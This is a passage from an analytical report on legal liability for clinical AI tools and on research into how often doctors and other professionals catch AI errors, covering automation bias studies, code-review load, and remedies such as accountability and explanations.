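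The AMA's *Minimum Payer Communication Quality Standards* (2025), a resolution on another subject, reprints the association's AI policies, one of which dates from 2019, before the current wave of AI. That policy puts liability on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm, which is close to Calabresi and Melamed's principle. Under the policy, whoever makes a tool compulsory must take "all applicable liability" if the tool stops people from reducing a risk. Developers of AI that diagnoses or treats patients autonomously must accept liability for its failures and insure against them. A company that uses a secrecy clause to hide faults is liable for any harm.

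The AMA and Lummis agree that vendors should disclose far more. The AMA's list includes where the training data came from and how old it is, whether clinicians tested the tool on the kinds of patients it is meant for, and how it performed at similar practices. Lummis would protect a vendor from lawsuits if it disclosed these things. The AMA would require the disclosure by law and still leave the vendor open to lawsuits, which gives the vendor a reason to fix the faults it discloses.

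The AMA represents doctors, and its proposals favour them. It also wants doctors to keep control. Under its policies, AI must not create a record on a physician's behalf without that physician's "final review", and with few exceptions a qualified physician should be able to override the AI in medical decisions. If doctors insist on making the final decision, it is hard to argue that they bear no responsibility for it. The policies partly address this by protecting physicians who neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about a tool's safety. A doctor who signed an obviously impossible dose could still be at fault, because the doctor, as well as the tool, would have made a mistake.

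It can also be hard to say when a tool is compulsory. A 2026 Kentucky law gives doctors a way to skip an insurer's advance approval if the insurer has approved at least 93% of their requests over 12 months. A doctor who makes 100 requests a year can have seven refused and still qualify. Greater Louisville Medical Society's *Protecting Physicians from Proprietary Clinical Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2026), a resolution for the state medical association's August meeting, argues that this pushes doctors to follow insurers' algorithms even when a patient needs something else. No one orders them to, but an eighth refusal would end the exemption.

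The Louisville doctors asked for insurers and their software vendors to share "equal" liability for harm when an algorithm dictates what is medically necessary. They also asked for a ban on contracts that shift all the blame to the doctor. Equal shares would be easier for a court to apply than the AMA's approach of determining who was best placed to prevent the harm, but cruder, since a vendor whose software worked exactly as the insurer specified would owe as much as the insurer.

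### A compulsory tool with hidden inputs

The two proposals are easiest to compare on a case that is hard for both. Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to use software that recommends doses of a blood thinner. The kidneys clear the drug, so a patient with failing kidneys needs less of it. The software recommends a full dose for one patient and displays "normal kidney function" as the reason. It used a three-week-old blood test, taken before the patient's kidneys began to fail, because last night's result never reached it. The screen does not show which result it used. The doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a serious bleed.

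Under the state medical boards' position, the doctor is responsible. The doctor could have checked the laboratory system for a newer result, but would have to do so for every patient to be safe, because nothing on the screen distinguishes an old result from a new one. To use invented figures, if the hospital prescribes the drug 30,000 times a year and each search takes a minute, its doctors would spend 500 hours a year searching. It would take far less work for the vendor to display the date of the blood test next to the dose, or for the hospital to set up an alarm for results that fail to arrive.

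Under the RISE Act, the vendor would probably be immune if it warned in its documents that the software relies on the latest result it receives and cannot detect when one is missing. The patient could still sue the doctor and the hospital under ordinary malpractice law. The vendor would therefore face little risk of liability for leaving the result's date off the screen. The hospital would have good reason to read the warning and set up the alarm, which is the best argument for the bill in this case. But the warning would help the doctor little, because the doctor would know that some recommendations rely on old results but not which ones.

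Under the AMA's policy, the doctor would be protected and the hospital would be responsible because it made the tool compulsory. That is a good result if the hospital's own network lost the blood test, but less good if the vendor's software discards recent results at every hospital that uses it. The AMA's two principles then assign liability to different parties, because the vendor is best placed to prevent the harm, but the 2019 policy puts "all applicable liability" on whoever issued the mandate if the mandate kept others from reducing the risk. A hospital could recover its losses if its contract made the vendor responsible for software faults, which helps to explain why the AMA cares so much about indemnification clauses that protect the vendor instead.

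Another weakness of the AMA's proposal is that the vendor writes the instructions. The vendor could state in its manual that users must confirm every laboratory result before accepting a dose. Doctors too busy to do this would no longer be using the tool as intended, and almost all doctors would lose the protection. The same instruction would help the vendor qualify for immunity under the RISE Act.

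Both proposals would work better if a vendor could not rely on an instruction that its product makes impractical to follow. In this case, the software would have to show doctors the date of the blood test before the vendor could ask them to check it.

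## How often professionals catch AI errors

The rules for doctors and lawyers assume that professionals find the errors in AI output. Researchers can test this by giving professionals output that contains known errors and seeing how often they accept it. Most of these experiments have involved doctors, and the results differ widely, in large part because the researchers counted different things. In one, inexperienced radiologists gave the right answer for only a fifth of the images on which the AI was wrong. In another, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the AI in only about 7% of assessments.

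### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), predates most of today's tools. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists thought was from an AI system, though the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

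When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones got 19.8% right, the moderately experienced 24.8%, and even the very experienced only 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated an image as more suspicious than it was, which in a real clinic would mean unnecessary tests for healthy women.

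These percentages only approximate catch rates, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong grade and then chose a different wrong one still counted as wrong. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have graded correctly alone. If those 12 were unusually hard, the radiologists would have made some of the mistakes without the AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

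Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham avoided some of these problems by using a commercial AI tool and the mistakes it actually made. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how 10 readers assessed 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they identified) fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% with the AI.

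False alarms had the opposite effect. In another 14 cases, the tool had marked something on a normal mammogram. The readers correctly cleared 21% of these cases when working alone and 39% when they could see the AI's mistaken marks. On one normal mammogram, six of the 10 readers saw something suspicious when working alone, but only two did after seeing that the tool had marked three areas. The tool had given those marks suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

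The study was a small pilot with an unusually high share of AI errors, 28 in 60 cases. But the difference between the two kinds of error makes sense, because a reader can inspect a mark and dismiss it, while nothing draws attention to a cancer that has no mark. The researchers suggest that vendors should focus on reducing missed cancers. But readers also took longer on cases with more marks, a median of 34 seconds for those with four or more compared with 25 seconds for those with none.

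Radiologists had similar trouble with the simpler detection software that came before modern AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study in which such software raised the sensitivity of the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six best by 14.5 points. Software that misses cancers can lower the best readers' sensitivity more, because they would have found more of those cancers alone. This could explain why the result seems to conflict with that of Dratsch and colleagues, whose most experienced readers were best at resisting wrong suggestions.

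### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

A larger experiment from the same period tested a biased model rather than a few wrong suggestions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read short case descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a normal AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while those from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%.

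The biased model did about four times as much harm as the normal model did good. On these figures, AI would help clinicians who saw a mixture of the two only if fewer than about 20% of the predictions came from the biased model (2.9 divided by 14.2). A hospital would hope for a much lower rate, but a model biased against one group of patients could easily be wrong that often within that group. The harm from the biased model was 2.3 points smaller when clinicians also saw explanations of the AI's predictions, but this difference could be due to chance.

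*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that, unlike these two experiments, used a chatbot. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the chatbot's advice unchanged, and the other half received advice with serious errors planted in three of the six cases.

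The physicians given only error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given advice with planted errors in half their cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1%. These differences understate the effect of a single piece of wrong advice, because the second group's averages include its error-free cases. If that group did as well as the other on those cases, its first choice was right in only about 62% of the cases with errors, or 54% by the trial's adjusted figures.

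So even physicians with training, other sources to consult and the freedom to ignore the chatbot often followed its wrong advice. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, found that warnings about the reliability of the advice raised scores by 7.6 points. Both groups received faulty advice, so the follow-up doesn't show whether a newer model's errors are more or less misleading.

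Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than those an AI makes naturally. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used natural errors. The researchers gave each of 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital five real cases of rare blood diseases. The doctors made a diagnosis alone, revised it after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and revised it again after reading the chatbot's reasoning. The less experienced doctors improved with the AI, while the specialists showed no significant benefit. When the right diagnosis was not on the list, doctors often failed to improve and some did worse.

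A list that omits the right diagnosis does not help a doctor who started with a wrong one, but it does not leave the doctor worse off either. In a separate test on 158 patient records, an earlier version of the same model left the right diagnosis out of its top ten 29.7% of the time, almost exactly the rate of wrong suggestions that Dratsch and colleagues planted. Current models would probably do better, but an error rate that would be implausible for routine screening can be realistic for rare diseases.

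Good advice can also help much more than it did in the Jabbour experiment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a right decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were alone. The factor of ten presumably refers to the odds, since someone who is already right more than 10% of the time can't become ten times as likely to be right. If professionals were right 60% of the time alone, for example, multiplying the odds by ten would make them right about 94% of the time. With a benefit this large, an AI tool could give wrong advice quite often and still make its users more accurate on average.

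### Experts who answer before seeing the AI

In some experiments, experts first give their own answer, so researchers can see when the AI changes a right answer into a wrong one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. After a two-week break, the experts estimated again with an AI's figure in front of them. In about 7% of the 560 assessments, or a little under 40, an expert who had been right alone accepted a wrong figure from the AI.

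The experts were nevertheless more accurate overall with the AI than without it. The 7% rate is also consistent with a 2012 review that Rosbach and colleagues cite, which found rates between 6% and 11% in various medical fields.

The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and those in which the expert was wrong from the start. Neither kind could add to the 7%, so it doesn't follow that the pathologists caught 93% of the AI's errors.

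An expert who estimates a percentage can also catch part of an error. Researchers who study advice measure its influence with the formula

w = (F − I) ÷ (A − I),

where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, w is 0.5. In a different analysis of the same question, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own first one.

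If the pathologist's 40% was right, the final estimate contains half of the AI's error. Splitting the difference is often sensible because two imperfect estimates tend to be more accurate together than either is alone, which may be why the experts improved on average. But it also means they only partly corrected many of the AI's errors. Splitting the difference isn't possible when a doctor has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient is allergic to penicillin.

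Outside medicine, *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people with teaching experience could spot errors by an AI that judges teaching videos. The AI scores each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve raters watched 12 videos and scored them alone. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points off, which gave 26 usable errors. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were deliberate.

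The raters caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning that they marked their agreement as 1 or 2 out of 5. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, with 29% caught when the score was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. Four points is the largest error possible on this scale, equivalent to giving the worst possible video top marks.

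In some ways this was an easy test, because the raters had just formed their own opinions and the researchers had removed errors that nobody could verify from the video itself. But video quality is partly a matter of taste, whereas a lawyer can look up whether a citation exists. The raters' own first scores agreed only moderately, so some raters may have thought a planted score was reasonable.

Dong and colleagues also report that the raters seldom changed their own scores, even when they disagreed with the AI. They revised 21% of their scores after a planted error and 17% after a correct AI score. Raters whose own scores were right had no reason to change them, which makes these low rates less worrying. Failing to make a change would matter much more with an AI scribe, because a mistake that the doctor notices but doesn't correct goes into the patient's record.

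### Why the figures differ so much

The same behaviour can produce very different percentages depending on how it is counted. A 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, used a third way of counting. According to Bauer, automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help.

To see how these measures relate, suppose that a doctor reads 100 scans with an AI tool that is wrong about 10 of them. Working alone, the doctor would have been right about 8 of those 10, but with the AI is right about only 4. The doctor also makes 2 mistakes on the other 90 scans. (These figures are invented.)

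- The catch rate is 40%, because the doctor was right about 4 of the 10 scans that the AI got wrong.
- The AI turned a right answer into a wrong one in 4% of all assessments, which is the kind of figure that the pathology study reports.
- Automation bias caused 50% of the doctor's errors, 4 out of 8, which is the kind of figure that the knee study reports.

A hospital needs the 40% figure, although a vendor could truthfully cite the 4% and a critic the 50%.

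The number of errors that researchers plant also matters. The AI was wrong in 30% of test cases in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, 47% in the Nottingham study and 50% for the Pakistani physicians who received faulty advice. The total harm in such experiments will be much larger than in a clinic that uses a good tool. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time and very experienced radiologists get 45.5% of those cases right, both the AI and the radiologist will be wrong in about 16% of all cases. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, that figure could not exceed 1%, even if the radiologists caught nothing.

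The catch rate could well be lower in a clinic than in an experiment. A doctor who has seen 200 good drafts in a row has more reason to relax than a participant who has noticed two or three blunders in an hour. Dratsch and colleagues partly allowed for this by starting with 10 correct suggestions, but 10 images are a poor substitute for months of good experience.

Experiments that remove the danger and time pressure of real practice could also overstate or understate how often doctors catch AI errors. Doctors presumably take more care when a patient could be hurt, but in practice they have less time. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, whereas the doctors in the Davis pilot typically took 38 seconds to rate a scribe's draft, though they had just seen the patient.

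Some of the harm in these experiments would have occurred without AI. Sánchez describes one in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases. A senior doctor who signs a trainee's note may therefore miss errors for much the same reasons. When a hospital decides whether doctors can safely review AI drafts, it should compare them with doctors who review human drafts rather than with a standard of perfect accuracy.

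### Whether a leaky check is better than none

A reviewer who catches 44% of errors misses more than half of them, but that is still better than no review. In at least one case, review did much better. *For the record*, a review of research on software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of nearly 88%.

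The figure is probably too optimistic for AI scribes. Speech recognition is meant to transcribe every word, whereas scribes summarise the conversation and so have more chances to leave something out. *For the record* warns that reviewers find omissions especially hard to spot. Thorough review is also slow. In a simulation the paper cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

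Reviewers can also make the output worse by rejecting something that was right. The earlier formula for how many errors get through, N × e × (1 − d), ignores this. Let f be the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes. Review then reduces the number of errors only if it fixes more than it adds, or

e × d > (1 − e) × f.

For the teaching videos, d was 44%, and f would have been 10% if the raters had replaced every score they objected to. With those figures, review would help only if the AI were wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, reviewers of 1,000 outputs would fix 22 of the 50 errors but spoil 95 correct outputs, raising the total from 50 errors to 123.

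Real reviewers would rarely do that badly, because a sensible reviewer looks again before changing anything. But when a disagreement can't be settled quickly, the reviewer may be the one who is wrong. One of the teaching videos placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation. One of them admitted to not knowing enough biology to judge.

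The same problem may have affected a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez considers the most rigorous test of chatbots in open-ended diagnosis. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done much better if they had copied its answers.

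The trial does not show that hospitals should let chatbots diagnose patients alone. Someone had already examined the patients in the written cases and decided which facts to include, which is a large part of a doctor's job. The trial also tested doctors who could ask a chatbot for help, rather than doctors who had to approve or reject its finished answer. Still, the trial is a good reason not to assume that adding a human always makes an AI's output more accurate. GPT-4 is also far behind the best models of late 2026, and as AI improves, a larger share of reviewers' objections will be mistaken unless reviewers become more selective.

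The best evidence that an imperfect combination of people and AI can work comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening by radiologists or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other, while radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

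This is compatible with the Nottingham finding that readers do much worse on cancers that the AI misses. Suppose that an AI tool marks 850 out of 1,000 cancers and misses 150. If readers' sensitivity on those 150 falls from 71% without AI to 39% with it, they miss 48 cancers that they would have found alone. They still find more cancers overall if the AI's marks help them find more than 48 extra cancers among the other 850, which requires a rise in sensitivity of just under 6 percentage points. The Swedish trial had no group that relied on AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added, or how many of the AI's errors they caught.

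The first experiments in the table below come closest to measuring how often professionals catch AI errors. The rest measure how much incorrect AI advice lowered accuracy, or how often it changed an answer.

| Study | Participants and task | Catch rate or nearest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues (2026) | 12 raters with teaching experience, AI scores for videos | Caught 44% of planted errors; objected to 10% of correct scores |
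| Dratsch and colleagues (2023) | 27 radiologists, mammograms | Right on 19.8% to 45.5% of images with a wrong suggestion, depending on experience |
| Nottingham study, from AuntMinnie | 10 mammogram readers | Found 39% of cancers that the AI missed, against 71% alone; cleared 39% of its false alarms, against 21% alone |
| Speech recognition, from *For the record* | Human reviewers of clinical notes | Clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% |
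| Trial of AI-trained physicians (2025) | 44 physicians, six written cases | First-choice diagnosis right 76.1% of the time with errors in half the cases, against 90.5% with clean advice |
| Jabbour and colleagues (2023) | 457 hospital clinicians, written cases | Accuracy 11.3 points lower with a biased model than alone |
| Simulation, from Liu and colleagues | 223 health professionals | Accuracy below baseline when the AI was wrong |
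| Yu and colleagues (2025) | 28 doctors, rare blood diseases | Diagnoses often failed to improve, or got worse, when the AI was wrong |
| Rosbach and colleagues (2026) | 28 pathology experts, tumour cell estimates | AI turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 7% of assessments |
| Wang and colleagues (2023), from Bauer | 40 clinicians, knee scans | Automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors made with AI |

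## Why professionals miss AI errors, and what helps

Professionals miss AI errors for several reasons, and the remedies differ. A doctor with no time to read a draft needs more time or fewer drafts, while one who reads it all but believes a false statement needs a better way to check it.

### Automation bias

Much of the early research on automation bias comes from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events on these instruments and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those 6, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%.

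During another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average (65%), even though the researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and the instruments could not. They also underrated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Even so, students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with the aid, compared with 84 without it.

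*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people don't look at evidence that contradicts the machine, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The paper links the weak form to negligence. Suppose an AI-drafted note says "Continue tacrolimus" after the doctor has stopped the drug. A doctor who signs it without reading it shows the weak form. A stricter duty to read would not help with the strong form, in which the doctor remembers stopping the drug but decides that the note must be right.

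Students have little reason to care about a simulated gauge, so experiments like Skitka's may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies that looked for automation bias. Nine found it and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave experts tasks unrelated to their jobs. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

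This is a good reason not to apply Skitka's percentages to doctors, but it doesn't make doctors immune. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were reading mammograms, a real radiology task, and they still followed many of the wrong suggestions. The studies in the survey also differed in their tasks, not only their participants. Most of those that found bias asked for predictions about the future, and people rely on a machine more when the task is harder. A doctor who checks a present fact, such as an allergy, should therefore do better than an online worker who predicts a crime.

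### Rare errors, plausible errors and the effort of fixing them

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005, *Nature*) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among radiologists. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read only those 100 cases, half of which had cancer, they missed 12%.

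Neither experiment involved AI, but someone checking a good AI draft for errors is also looking for something rare. The results support the assumption in the earlier hospital example that doctors catch a smaller share of errors as a tool improves.

How often people catch AI errors also depends on the kind of error. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 online participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of numbers with a mistake such as a wrong digit, about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

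AI writes fluently even when it is wrong, so clumsy sentences rarely alert readers to its errors. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries written by AI or physicians. Reviewers who did not know which were which rated the AI's summaries as highly as the physicians' for overall quality, although the AI's contained more errors, mostly omissions.

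A reader who spots an error still has to fix it. In the greenhouse gas experiment, half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group made fewer corrections and accepted more errors than the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) cites this result as evidence that people correct AI less often when doing so takes effort.

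Participants who had to enter corrections missed more errors but raised fewer false objections. Overall, they were right slightly more often (68% compared with 66%), though that advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. In medicine, fewer false objections usually wouldn't make up for more missed errors, because a missed allergy does more harm than an unnecessary edit. Vendors can reduce the problem by making errors as easy to fix as to accept.

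### More output than people can review

Time pressure makes this worse. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

The best evidence on what happens when AI output outgrows its reviewers comes from software, where a colleague usually reviews each change to the code before it joins the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year, and the company roughly reached it in ten months. Total changes grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

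Humans reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Because the total number of changes had also tripled, the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Human reviewers wrote comments on 21% of changes, down from 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

Yet the share of changes that the company later reversed fell slightly. Human reviewers may have been catching little that the AI reviewers or later tests would have missed. He and colleagues are cautious about this, because reversals don't include unnoticed defects or code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes also grew faster than changes in general, and it is unclear from the study whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality,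 but they don't show that human review was unnecessary. They are less reassuring for doctors, who can't reverse a dose of penicillin the way a programmer can reverse a bad change.

Other studies of programmers suggest the company was not unusual. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 code reviewers said they had more changes to review than before AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes by people working with AI closed without an explicit review.

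*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI probably account for much of it. The review rate fell below 30% for the most automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators".

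### How thoroughly health professionals say they check

Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian hospital and its medical university in early 2026. Of these, 56 used AI at least once a week for clinical documents, most of them with ChatGPT. They said they checked an average of 70% of the outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Almost two-thirds had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

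People tend to overstate how carefully they work, so the true share may be below 70%. Even if 70% is right, these professionals would catch only 42% of errors overall if they caught 60% of those in the documents they checked and none in the rest. Many of them used a public chatbot that nobody at the hospital had to buy or test, so their own reading may have been the only check.

Users who trusted the AI more said they checked less of its output. The survey can't show whether trust made them check less, because someone who has checked many drafts and found few errors has reason both to trust the tool and to check less. The 56 users also came from a single centre, and fewer than half of the invited staff took part.

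### Loss of skill

Professionals who rely on AI may also become worse at the work they are supposed to check. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. This is a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth, not 6% as Bengio and colleagues describe it.

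The study compared different patients in the three months before and after the change, so something other than AI may have contributed. Three months is also a short time for doctors to forget what a growth looks like. They may instead have lost the habit of searching carefully because they expected the software to flag growths, and a habit should be easier to recover than a skill. Either way, a hospital cannot assume that a doctor who has worked with AI for a year will check its output as well as on the first day.

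### Whether accountability improves checking

The law mostly deals with missed errors by holding someone accountable for them. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether this makes people check more carefully by varying what participants were accountable for in a simulated flying task. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The paper attributed missed events to lapses of attention, and obedience to wrong instructions to a failure to consider other information, combined with a belief that the machine's judgment was better.

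A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, supports the same conclusion. It gave 52 students an aid for telling friends from enemies in simulated combat. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and students with the 60% aid made more mistakes. That difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

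Accountability helped professionals less. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern among students as well as pilots. But careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable made them careful.

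Money has not helped much either. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth, and it made no difference. The bonus was small, though, and most participants were unlikely to win it. Attitudes mattered more, since people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors.

Accountability therefore seems to help most when people would otherwise have little at stake. Doctors and lawyers are more like the pilots, because they already answer for their work to patients, clients and licensing bodies. Liability also differs from the accountability in these experiments, because a lawsuit usually comes years after the mistake, if at all, and only after someone has been hurt. Most missed errors therefore have no consequences for the person who missed them. A hospital that reread a few of each doctor's signed notes every month would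 come closer to what worked with students. The evidence that more liability would make professionals catch more AI errors is weak, and it would not give doctors more time to read.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing an AI's suggestion first sways people, they could form their own view before looking at it. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude from several studies that people who do this rely on AI more appropriately and decide more accurately. But the remedy is only partial. In the study by Dong and colleagues, raters scored every teaching video before seeing the AI's scores and still caught fewer than half of the planted errors.

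Deciding first also uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. A doctor who writes a full note before reading the scribe's version has no need for a scribe. The doctor could instead enter only the allergies and medication changes, and the software could flag any difference from its draft. This would take a few seconds and catch omissions, which doctors are otherwise likely to miss.

### Explanations and links to sources

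The FDA exempts some decision support software from review on the assumption that a doctor who sees the software's reasoning can judge it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested how much different explanations helped 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases. Some worked alone, and the rest received GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

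Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. The plain diagnosis improved accuracy by 5.0 points and the ranked list by 2.5, but those gains could be due to chance.

It is less clear whether the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, 30.4% of the radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis, compared with 30.6% of those who saw the plain answer. Some of the benefit probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it didn't (75%). The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

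The ranked list protected radiologists least from the AI's mistakes. When its first diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, 80% of radiologists gave that diagnosis. These percentages are based on few cases, since GPT-4's first choice was wrong for seven of the 20 patients in the list format and four in the step-by-step format. The result is still surprising, because a list is supposed to make doctors consider alternatives. The FDA's 2022 guidance was more lenient towards software that gave a list than software that gave a single answer.

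*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out alone. Links to sources can make checking that easy. A lawyer can open a cited case, and a doctor can replay the few seconds of conversation from which the scribe took "Continue tacrolimus". But if an allergy is missing from the note, there is no sentence to link to a source. Ziadeh and Knoche also warn that tired users may look only at what the AI has highlighted. A fixed field that displays "allergies: nothing recorded" would be more useful for catching omissions.

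### Telling users the error rate

A doctor who knows that an AI scribe makes errors in 5% of notes still doesn't know which notes to reread. Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible, and even underestimated its reliability, but they followed most of its wrong instructions. Ziadeh and Knoche found some evidence that model cards reduce automation bias and some that they have no effect.

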